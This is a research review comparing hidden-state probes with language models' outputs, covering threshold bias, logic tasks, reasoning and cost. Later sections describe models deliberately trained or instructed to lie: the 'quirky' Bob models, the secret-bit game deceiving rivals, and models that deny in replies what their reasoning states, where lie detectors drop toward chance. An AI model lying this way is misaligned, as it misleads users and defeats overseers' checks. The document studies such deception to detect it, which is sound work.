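Liu and colleagues found that the probes' confidence matched their accuracy well, while the models were often confidently wrong. When the two methods disagreed, at least one was usually unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues concluded that better calibration explained much of the probes' success. But calibration describes the pattern of errors more than its cause, because rescaling a model's confidence doesn't change which of two answers it prefers.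 Moving the threshold between the answers can change that preference, and might have recovered part of the gain on CREAK, where the models' accuracy was close to chance.

Two further results count against the idea that the probe simply reads out knowledge that the output lacks. A weighted average of the two methods' probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, reaching 90.5% for GPT-J on SciQ, so the outputs contained some information that the probe did not capture. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled questions, the model's answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was 1.7 points better on BoolQ.

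*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) instead used labelled answers to steer models as they wrote. It looked for directions associated with true statements inside LLaMA and two models derived from it, then shifted the models' activations in those directions. The accuracy of probes like these on TruthfulQA measures a different task from the share of true answers that the model writes. Guessing is enough for a probe to judge about half of a balanced set of answers correctly, but there is no such floor for writing true answers.

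### Clues in the visible answer

A probe may also succeed because wrong answers are visibly flawed. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions of logic problems and compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. Two strong language models graded the answers. With Qwen3-4B, the ten features predicted correctness on unfamiliar problems with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the ten features didn't help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot from the text alone.

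The original labels were also unreliable. Villuri and colleagues marked an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. This rule marked 15.7% of answers correct, but only 5.5% were correct under strict grading, so about two thirds of the answers marked correct were wrong. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and wording, which hidden states also encode. A probe can therefore predict these labels well, even on new problems, without detecting whether the answer is right.

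These results come from a logic task, and how far they apply elsewhere depends on each study's design. The experiments of Orgad and colleagues are the most vulnerable to the same problem. For nearly all their datasets, they counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases, and looking for a name like "Blaenavon" is much safer than counting keywords in a long conclusion. But how they located the exact answer also depended on the label. For open-ended questions, they located the reference answer in replies that contained it and asked a language model to extract the answer from the rest. If the two procedures tend to end on different kinds of token, the probe could learn that difference.

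The objection about labels applies only weakly to the study by Gekhman and colleagues. A language model compared each answer with the reference, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand and estimated its accuracy at above 99%. For every type of question, at least 90% of the answers it accepted were right. Requiring an exact match would have missed between 60% and 81% of the right answers. Visible clues should also be weaker in this study, because the prompt asked only for a name and K compares only answers to the same question. However, the study didn't compare the probe with a text-only classifier. Running one on the length and wording of the same candidates would show how much of the 40% gap depends on hidden states.

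The question-only probes run before the model answers, so they can't use clues in the answer, but they can use the difficulty of the question. In the logic task, four simple features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on unfamiliar problems better than any probe that read the hidden states before the answer. In contrast, when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues moved from trivia to other factual questions, their probe beat the question classifier. Liu and colleagues used labels that came with the datasets, so keyword matching isn't an issue, but the wording of a false claim or a wrong option could still have helped their probe.

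## Controlled experiments that locate where the answer is lost

Researchers don't control why a model gets a question wrong on an ordinary benchmark, so a probe's advantage over prompting usually has several possible explanations. Some researchers have instead built the questions from scratch, and in some cases the errors too. In the most detailed study of this kind, Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic problem.

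### The logic task

The experiment uses 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 topics, which gives 600 sets of premises with one valid conclusion each. The prompt contains the premises, a candidate conclusion and an instruction to answer with one word, YES or NO. Leaving one structure out of the training set tests a probe on a new form of argument, using topics that were in its training data.

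Each valid conclusion is paired with a false one that differs by a single edit. In 527 of the 600 pairs, the edit reverses the meaning, for example by inserting "not". In 46 it replaces something named in the conclusion with something else from the premises, and in 27 it swaps two parts of the sentence. One swap turns "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" into a claim that the module builds and CI marks the application. Both versions contain the same words, so word counts can't distinguish them.

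A language model wrote these edits and might have left traces of its style in them. Villuri and colleagues therefore used fixed rules to make another 503 false conclusions, and Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of those too. Listing the two permitted answers in the other order made no difference. When they negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, accuracy fell to 38%. The model now answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were for false conclusions, where the correct answer had become YES.

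The probe did much better, with an AUC of 0.968 on both sets of false conclusions combined. Its AUC ranged from 0.994 for rule-made negations to about 0.8 for replaced names. A score based on word overlap between the conclusion and the premises reached only 0.759.

Part of the probe's success has nothing to do with logic. A probe given no premises still had an AUC of 0.933 on negations. Most of the 600 false twins are negations, so the overall AUC partly measures plausibility. Villuri and colleagues ran this control on the probe but not on the logit margin, which may also benefit from plausibility.

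### Three model sizes

The table compares three Qwen3 models on the 1,200 problems. The fitted threshold is a single number chosen on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Forced choice with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Probe, accuracy | 89.8% | 95.0% | – |
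| Logit margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

For the smallest model, the fitted threshold was 2.93, so the corrected answer was YES only if the logit for YES exceeded the logit for NO by more than 2.93. Setting the threshold at the median difference between the two logits worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

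The normal-curve formulas predicted the 0.6B model's corrected accuracy to within a point, but they are less accurate for the 4B model. Its true and false margins lie 3.74 standard deviations apart, which should give an AUC of 0.996 and an accuracy of 96.9%. The measured values are 0.979 and 92.7%, so those margins can't follow normal curves very closely.

The probe beats the corrected forced choice by only 8.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B. On Qwen3-4B, it gains about 2 points, with or without the correction, but the probe and the model disagree more often than that small gain suggests. The probe correctly answered 52 (63.4%) of the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong. Its 95.0% accuracy means 60 errors in total, so it must also have missed about 30 problems that the model got right. McNemar's test gives z = (52 − 30) / √82 = 2.4, which is significant at the 5% level if the problems are treated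 as independent, although those with the same structure are related.

Model size may not be the only reason the lead in AUC shrinks, because Villuri and colleagues read the answer token in the 0.6B model but the last token of the prompt in the other two.

The 8B model's threshold is about right, with 53.1% of margins above zero. Its free-text score is low because 113 replies contained no YES or NO. Accuracy on the other replies was 93.7%.

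In these models, the bias toward YES seems to come from pretraining rather than from training that rewards agreeable replies, and it seems to disappear with size. The version of Qwen3-0.6B without that later training also answered YES almost every time, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The 4B version without it had almost no offset.

### Ninety ways of asking

If a misplaced threshold causes the errors, changing the prompt should change accuracy mainly by moving the margins up or down together. Villuri and colleagues tested this on five models from three families, with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders. The labels were meaningful words in 90 of the 120 combinations.

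Across those 90, the rank correlation between threshold offset and accuracy was −0.93, where −1 would mean that a larger offset always went with lower accuracy. Beyond an offset of about 2, accuracy was at chance for every model.

A large enough offset brings any model down to about 50% on a balanced test, which makes the correlation less surprising. The ranking itself changed little, and this result is more informative. AUC for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 across all 18 prompts. Correcting the threshold reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 points to 2.2. SmolLM2-1.7B fits this account less well because its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82.

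A threshold fitted on one phrasing also doesn't always work for another. With Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was 77 to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63 to 75% when their offsets differed by two standard deviations. Anyone using the correction has to re-estimate it for each prompt.

### What worked examples change

Few-shot prompting has much the same effect as setting a new threshold. Villuri and colleagues placed four worked examples before each of 1,120 problems and compared the problem's margin with and without them. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893.

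The examples changed how some problems ranked by margin (the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79), but the new order was hardly better than the old one. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, which is more than recentring can explain.

This makes a few-shot prompt a stronger baseline than it might appear. If a probe beats a few-shot prompt by ten points on a yes/no task, probably little of that gain comes from the prompt's threshold being misplaced, whereas the same gain over a zero-shot prompt could come entirely from the threshold.

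### Where a new threshold fails

The other 30 prompts used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margins had an AUC of 0.03, meaning the model ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid problems backwards. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

An AUC of 0.03 is still very informative, because reversing the sign of every margin would make it 0.97. Someone with a few labelled problems could detect the wrong sign, so this failure can also be repaired using only the logits.

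A second task removes the plausibility clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows moves such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up". The model judges a claim about the ant's final position, which in this example is (−3, 2). Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the claim alone doesn't show whether it is true. A probe given only the claim had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

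| Model and path length | Logit margin, AUC | Probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 to 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On the longer paths, neither the margin nor the probe reliably separated true from false, even though the probe had 1,600 problems. This is evidence that the method doesn't produce a gap in every case.

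The shorter paths are evidence against the claim that the logits already contain most of the hidden answer. By the normal-curve formulas, the best threshold would give about 56% accuracy and the probe about 65%, so the probe accounts for most of what can be recovered. The probe probably didn't learn the task from its labels, because a weighted sum couldn't check whether the claimed position matches the true one if the hidden state stored them separately. With Qwen3-1.7B, the threshold mattered more, and correcting it raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

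Villuri and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. Both tasks are synthetic and in English, and no model has more than 8 billion parameters. The probes show only a correlation, because the researchers did not move the threshold inside a model to see whether its replies changed.

### A second group finds a larger gap

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, ran similar tests on the newer Qwen3.5 models, using logic problems whose answers were true, false or unknown. They scored each answer by adding the log-probability of the word to that of a closing tag. Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems.

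The correction adds a separate constant to each answer's score, chosen so that the model gives each answer equally often on a set of unlabelled problems. In one example, the correct answer, "true", scored −5.89, below "unknown" at −3.49. The correction added 3.25 to "true" and nothing to "unknown", which gave "true" the highest score, −2.64. The third answer, "false", gained 1.55 but still had the lowest score.

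With three answers, only two of the constants matter, and as few as 25 unlabelled problems were enough to estimate them. These are the accuracies in per cent on a test set with unfamiliar vocabulary:

| | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer string | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Logits of the answer words | 33.3 | 56.1 | 57.4 |
| Answer string with constants | 38.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Probe | 66.1 | 77.4 | 83.0 |

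The constants close about half of the gap between the string score and the probe for the two larger models, and 15% of it for the smallest. The fitted threshold closed 78% of the equivalent gap for Qwen3-0.6B in Villuri and colleagues' logic task.

For the 2B model, the corrected answers are close to random. The constants turned 272 wrong answers right and 224 right answers wrong. Replacing 1,000 identical answers with evenly spread random ones would make about 222 changes of each kind. For the 9B model, the constants turned 371 wrong answers right and 102 right answers wrong, so its scores clearly contained information about individual problems.

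Yan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the output layer, whose direction differs from the one that encodes the answer. This may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the logits of the answer words in the table are uncorrected. The corrected strings aren't a good substitute, because the closing tag itself lowers accuracy. For the 9B model, the first token of the answer alone scored 56.8%, compared with 33.3% for the whole string. Adding constants to the logits of the answer words would match the test by Villuri and colleagues more closely.

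Threshold repair can also improve accuracy much less than it did in either study. *RBCorr* (2026) corrected the bias of several models using sets of 100 examples and describes the accuracy gains on individual datasets as low. The largest gains were on SNLI, a test with three possible answers. But these models had few-shot prompts, which may already have done most of the recentring.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

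In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to make errors, whereas the errors of the models discussed so far were unintended. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models, the same kind that EleutherAI used to test VINC-S, answer correctly for "Alice" and apply a mistaken rule for "Bob".

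Bob's rules are meant to be plausible mistakes. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 41 he rejects 64 and accepts 74. When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he checks only for words such as "not" and "never".

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured success as

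share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where all three terms are AUCs for the correct answer. The ceiling is a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the final layer on his own prompts, which serves as a stand-in for the model's output.

Logistic regression on contrast pairs performed best, recovering 89% of the gap between the floor AUC of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.89, for an AUC of about 0.85. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method then recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79.

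These averages combine results that vary widely between datasets. In the harder test, the share recovered was 92% for review sentiment but 40% for SciQ, a set of science questions. The measure is useless for the capitals and authors datasets, because the models barely learned Bob's mistakes and the floor is almost as high as the ceiling.

The choice of layer made a large difference. On Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore measured how far each layer's AUC on Alice's prompts exceeded 0.5, and chose the earliest layer with at least 95% of the best layer's margin. The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so someone who distrusts a model's output could apply it.

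The correct answer was still present in the final layer. A probe given correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUC of 0.862 there, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* also found the answer in the final layer, on a task where the model picked the right candidate out of about fifty only 25.5% of the time.

CCS did worse here than the supervised probes. In the harder test, it recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. The principal-component probe fell from 54% to 36%. Unsupervised probes should benefit from extra questions that nobody can label, but these two got worse.

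### Memorised errors

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) avoided the question of what a probe learns from its labels by not training a probe. In *Reason to Rote*, they trained small models from scratch to add four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the training examples a wrong answer. The models eventually memorised the wrong answers almost perfectly.

They then applied the model's output weights to the hidden states of earlier layers. This is the "early exit" method that Bashkansky and colleagues used as a baseline for CCS. At layer 2 of a four-layer model, it gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted examples and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. Always naming the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time. At the last layer, the method gave the correct digit for about 0% of the corrupted examples and the memorised wrong digit for about 100%.

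So the model still did much of the addition and then replaced the result. This is stronger evidence than a trained probe would give, because the early exit had no labels to learn arithmetic from. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that trained probes recovered correct results with more than 90% accuracy, even when the model's own answer was wrong. But as the paper acknowledges, those probes might have read the two numbers from the hidden states and learned to add them.

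### The right answer or the expected answer?

Mallen and colleagues point out that training a probe only on Alice's prompts leaves an ambiguity. The correct answer on those prompts is also the answer the model will give, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe should follow on prompts where they differ.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to examine where the answer is lost. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model earns a reward for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a particular letter.

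With an ally, the true bit and the answer that earns the reward are always equal. With a rival, they are always opposite. For any probe trained on ally prompts and tested on rival prompts,

AUC for the rewarded answer = 1 − AUC for the true bit

The probe may be tracking the other quantity, so an AUC near zero for the true bit doesn't show that the model has lost that bit.

This happened in a version of Gemma-2-9B that answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. A probe on the final layer, trained only on ally prompts, had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival prompts. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. In earlier layers, the ally-only probe also reached 1.000, which agrees with Mallen and colleagues' findings on middle and late layers.

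Jayabahu notes that the comparison isn't entirely fair because the second probe was trained on twice as many examples, including labelled rival prompts. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may detect a copy of the input instead of a result the model computed.

Testing on more ally prompts would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals and compared two probes on one version of the instructions. The first probe was trained on ally prompts from that version, and the second on ally prompts from a different version. Both were 100% accurate on new ally prompts, but on rival prompts the first had an AUC of 0.080 and the second had an AUC of 0.986.

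### Later tests of trained falsehood

The fixed names in the original quirky models gave detectors a shortcut. Mallen and colleagues had also trained a detector to flag prompts on which a model was following Bob's rule, and it reached an AUC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were mostly responding to any name other than Alice. They used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on unseen names. Detection became harder on nearly every dataset, and for Llama 3.1 8B the average AUC was below 0.8 on every dataset without arithmetic.

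This doesn't directly affect the recovered answers, since recognising "Bob" doesn't reveal whether a sum is correct. But Johnston and colleagues also found that Llama didn't learn to treat the two roles differently on three of the datasets, so an average over quirky models can include some that don't distinguish between the roles.

It is also unclear whether a model trained to state a falsehood still represents the truth or has only learned to produce the sentence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they represented the truth. They then trained 13 models that wrote the truth in their reasoning and denied it in their replies.

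Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities detected lies with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only prompted to lie, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Detecting a lie is a different task from recovering the answer, and the output-based classifier's accuracy fell along with that of the probes. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that a probe tested on prompted falsehoods will work on trained ones.

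### Why the designs disagree about output scores

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the hidden answer is already in the logits. Experiments on the quirky models suggest that the answer can be absent from the output yet easy to find inside the model. Both findings can be true because the outputs fail in different ways in the two cases.

| Prompt | What goes wrong in the output | Repair without a probe |
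|---|---|---|
| Logic task, YES or NO | All margins are too high | Move the threshold |
| Logic task, arbitrary letters | The margins are in reverse order | Reverse the answers |
| Secret bit, rival | The model gives the opposite bit | Reverse the answers to rivals |
| Quirky model, Bob | The model follows another rule | Change "Bob" to "Alice" |

Moving a threshold can't change the order of the margins. Qwen3-0.6B's margins were already in roughly the right order on the logic task, so a single new threshold corrected most of its answers. Fine-tuning on Bob's mistakes changes the order. If the model gives 74 a higher margin than 64, no threshold will accept 64 and reject 74. Reversing the order doesn't help either, because Bob correctly rejects most other wrong sums, and a reversed score would accept them.

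At the floor AUC of 0.53, the output retains little information about the answer. Assuming normally distributed scores, the best threshold would give about 52% accuracy, compared with about 72% for the probe's AUC of 0.79. This conversion is rough because both AUCs are averages over very different datasets.

But Mallen and colleagues chose this failure when they wrote Bob's rules. Their experiment shows that a probe can recover answers that no correction to the output scores would recover, but not how often ordinary models fail this way. Someone who knew about the names could also replace "Bob" with "Alice" and read the reply, so the probe is useful when nobody knows what triggers the errors. The errors in the logic task arose without anyone training them in, but they come from small models on one kind of problem. On the short mazes, the same 0.6B model's logits already contained much less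 information than its hidden states.

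## Comparisons with models that reason before answering

In most comparisons so far, the model had to answer immediately, with one word or an option letter. The models people use in 2026 usually write out their reasoning first, which can make the prompted answer far more accurate.

An immediate answer has to come from one pass through the layers. To work out (3 + 4) × 6 − 5 this way, a model must add, multiply and subtract in successive layers before it writes anything. If it can write "3 + 4 = 7" first, it can use the 7 from the text in later passes. The length of the text, rather than the number of layers, then limits the number of steps.

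An ideal probe is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as a forced choice, but this guarantee doesn't hold when the model reasons before answering. The answer then depends on calculations the model does after reading the question, so the hidden state at the end of the question may not contain the answer.

### A small model catches up with its probe

Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B reason for up to 2,048 tokens before judging each logic problem. This raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 90.2%. A probe of the model's internal representations when it answered immediately scored 89.8%, about five fewer correct answers out of 1,200. The probe was trained on 1,160 labelled problems each time, while the reasoning method required no labelled problems.

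Reasoning was more accurate than a corrected threshold, which scored 81.0%, but the model still favoured YES. It answered YES 701 times and NO 495 times, although half the conclusions were valid. These counts imply that in about 108 of its roughly 118 errors, it accepted an invalid conclusion. Villuri and colleagues don't report a new threshold or a new probe for the answers after reasoning, so either might have improved accuracy further.

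### School maths in several formats

Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show how much the baseline matters. In the table, the multiple-choice results come from Park and colleagues. The other figures for Qwen2.5 7B come from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Those for Qwen3 14B come from *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), which took a majority vote over several samples. Accuracy is in per cent.

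| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice between options | 47.8 | 63.5 |
| Probe choosing between options | 50.3 | 56.6 |
| Immediate answer, no options | 20 | – |
| Written steps, no options | 90 | 96.0 |
| Long reasoning, no options | – | 96.6 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe is 2.5 points more accurate than the immediate choice, while writing out steps raises accuracy on free answers by 70 points over answering immediately. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because a model can sometimes guess the right option but will almost never guess the right number. If there are four options and the model guesses whenever it can't solve a problem, the immediate choice's 47.8% accuracy corresponds to solving about 30% of the problems, and the probe's 50.3% to about 34%.

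This difference in format makes the probe look better against reasoning than it should. The probe needs a list of options, while a model that can work out 90% of the answers without options could presumably find most of them in a list.

A model run "without reasoning" may still write out steps. Qwen3 does this even when users switch off its thinking mode. On GSM8K, Luo and colleagues measured an average of 192 tokens with thinking off and 2,699 with it on, for a gain of only 0.6 points. But on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, thinking raised the 14B model's accuracy from 43.3% to 80.0%. A study that compares a probe with the non-thinking mode may therefore be using a fairly strong reasoning baseline.

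In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, reasoning before answering raised Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 52% to 77%, but it didn't help on every task. Accuracy rose by 87 points on multi-step arithmetic but only 2 on logical deduction with seven objects, and it fell by 6 points on film recommendations. None of the 25 tasks resembles TruthfulQA or BBQ, where Park and colleagues found their largest probe gains, so it is unclear how much of those gains would remain if the model reasoned before answering.

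### Training improves the reasoning more than the starting point

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, compared probes with written answers in seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Two had only pretraining, two had ordinary instruction training, and three had training for reasoning. The models could write long chains of reasoning, but the initial probe read the hidden state before the model wrote anything.

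There were 16 tasks, made from four sources at different difficulty levels and in true/false and multiple-choice forms:

- ZebraPuzzle, where clues determine who lives in which house
- MuseD, which consists of chains of syllogisms
- MATH, a set of competition problems, where the model judges one proposed answer or picks one of two
- HaluEval, a test of factual knowledge that needs little reasoning.

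The initial probe was more accurate than the written answers on 10 of the 16 tasks. But on difficult tasks, particularly the puzzles and MATH, the strongest reasoning models' written answers were more accurate than their initial probes.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how far the best of the other six models improved on the base model. Averaged over the 16 tasks, the largest gain was 3.4 points for the initial probe and 24.6 for written answers. These are the results for some of the tasks, with gains in percentage points:

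| Task | Initial probe, base model | Largest probe gain | Largest gain in written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraPuzzle, true/false, hard | 60.3% | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| ZebraPuzzle, multiple choice, hard | 37.0% | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| MuseD, true/false, hard | 92.4% | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| MATH, true/false | 64.9% | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| MATH, two candidates | 61.0% | 12.1 | 54.3 |

Some of the gain in written answers probably has little to do with reasoning. Accuracy on MATH with two candidates improved by 54.3 points, so the base model scored less than 46%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and later training could have fixed that without improving its maths.

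There are also reasons for caution about the initial probe's lead on 10 tasks. The probe learned from 20,000 labelled examples for each puzzle or syllogism task. It also trains the embeddings of special marker tokens and makes a small adjustment to the model's embedding layer, so it isn't purely linear. Zhang and colleagues say that the same probe on a network with random weights does about as well as always choosing the most common answer, which is true of most tasks. On two multiple-choice versions of MuseD, however, that probe scored 55% and 57%, compared with 25% for the most common answer.

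MuseD may allow a shortcut. In a valid syllogism, a negative premise leads to a negative conclusion, and a premise about "some" things leads to a conclusion about "some" things. When every premise is necessary, one can therefore usually tell the kind of conclusion from the kinds of premise, without following the chain. The pretrained model's probe scored 100% on all four versions in which every premise was necessary, and 89% and 92% on the two with irrelevant premises added, which is the pattern such a shortcut would produce. Because of the four perfect scores, written answers could not have beaten the probe on a quarter of the tasks.

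### How hidden states change during reasoning

To see how probe accuracy changed as the models reasoned, Zhang and colleagues added increasing amounts of each model's written text to the question, up to 5,120 tokens, and trained new probes on the result. Accuracy rose on the harder puzzles and MATH, especially in the reasoning models. It stayed fairly stable on HaluEval and generally fell on MuseD, where it had started near 100%.

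Before the model reasoned, the probe's confidence in the right answer was little better than chance at predicting whether the written answer would be right, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.61. After reasoning, the AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. The written answer therefore wasn't simply a report of something the probe could already read before the model reasoned.

On the tasks Zhang and colleagues followed in this way, probes that read the reasoning were generally more accurate than the written answers. This comparison is fairer than one with an immediate answer, because both methods benefit from the reasoning. But the reasoning may already state the answer, and the probes learn from labels. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the probes with a classifier that reads the same text without the model's hidden states.

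Another experiment tested whether extra computation alone makes the probe more accurate. The researchers gave the instruction-trained model a row of dots as long as its own reasoning, repeated copies of the question, or reasoning about an unrelated problem. None of these helped. Reasoning from a stronger model did help on the harder tasks, so the content of the text matters more than the number of extra passes through the network.

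### Predicting success without having the answer

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict whether a chain of reasoning would end in the right answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of maths problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong outcomes. Before the model had written any tokens, the predictions were between 60.0% and 76.4% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

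BERT, an older language model that saw only the text of the question, was between 53.5% and 69.1% accurate. Predictions from the hidden states were more accurate in all six comparisons, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Each comparison used 1,000 test questions, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. Success seems to be predictable mostly from features of the question, such as its difficulty.

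The best result, 76.4%, was for Llama on olympiad problems. To test whether the hidden states already contained the answers, Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama's reasoning on 100 problems and asked for an answer in two or three words. Llama answered correctly 22 times when stopped halfway and 33 times when stopped at 99% of the text. The problems were chosen so that full reasoning was right about half the time. So a probe can predict the model's success well before the model can state the answer.

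*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studied a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Among replies that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens, a probe predicted the eventual outcome with an AUC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, predictions from the hidden states after 32 tokens had an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for a baseline that used log-probabilities and features of the question. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

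Luo and colleagues tried to use such predictions to correct the reasoning. They paused the model, had it write a question about its partial solution, and trained a probe on the hidden states before and after that question. The probe predicted how often continuations from that point would be right. Its Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, was 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. These scores are hard to judge without a baseline, because if 90% of answers are right, always predicting 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.09.

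In the more selective version, the probe and a separate model that grades reasoning steps together flagged 539 cases, of which 277 had wrong answers. For each flagged case, the reasoning model generated and answered a question, then rewrote the doubtful step. Accuracy on these cases rose by only 0.22 points, because the rewriting made some right answers wrong while correcting others. Detecting an error in an immediate yes/no answer is enough to correct it, because the other answer must be right, but detecting an error in an open maths problem doesn't reveal the right answer.

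### Attempts to skip the reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* reports higher accuracy from adjusting a hidden state than from ordinary reasoning, which seems to make reasoning unnecessary. For each question, the researchers averaged the hidden states that gave the right answer when copied into a run where the model answered immediately, then subtracted half the average of the states that didn't. They rotated the last hidden state of the immediate run into the resulting direction. Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, above the 77% it reached with ordinary reasoning, and it wrote only 19 tokens per question.

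The rotation can't replace reasoning in practice, because finding the direction requires both the written chain and the correct answer. Averaging the directions across a whole task gave 50% accuracy, slightly below the 52% from answering immediately. Using a model to predict the direction from the question alone also brought no improvement. Even with a separate direction for each GSM8K problem, Qwen2.5 7B wrote about 52 tokens of working, so the rotation shortened the reasoning but didn't remove it.

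### What each method costs

A probe needs one pass over the question, and its own calculation is negligible. Reasoning adds another pass for every token the model writes. In Afzal and colleagues' data, a Chinese school exam problem averaged 76 tokens and Llama's reasoning averaged 327. Since a model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it reads or writes, reading the question and reasoning takes about five times as much calculation as reading the question alone. The difference in waiting time is larger, because the model can read the 76 tokens in parallel but has to write the 327 one after another.

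Most of the work for the probe is in collecting labels before it can be used. For this dataset, Afzal and colleagues needed 5,000 successful and 5,000 unsuccessful attempts, and Llama solved only 28% of the problems. Getting 5,000 successes at that rate takes about 18,000 attempts, or nearly 6 million tokens of reasoning, before the probe can save any tokens. A probe that predicts answers directly takes less computation to train if labelled questions already exist, because each question needs only a single pass. But it may need new labels for each new kind of question, as the medical probes did.

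A larger model that answers immediately is sometimes a better use of computation than a smaller one that reasons first. Qwen3-4B got 93.2% of the logic problems right with an immediate one-word reply, compared with 90.2% for Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning. Multiplying parameters, in billions, by tokens gives a rough estimate of computation. For a 300-token prompt, the larger model uses 4 × 300 = 1,200 units, and the smaller one uses 0.6 × (300 + 2,048) = 1,409 if it uses its full allowance of 2,048 tokens. On these assumptions, the larger model is more accurate and uses less computation, and it needs no labels.
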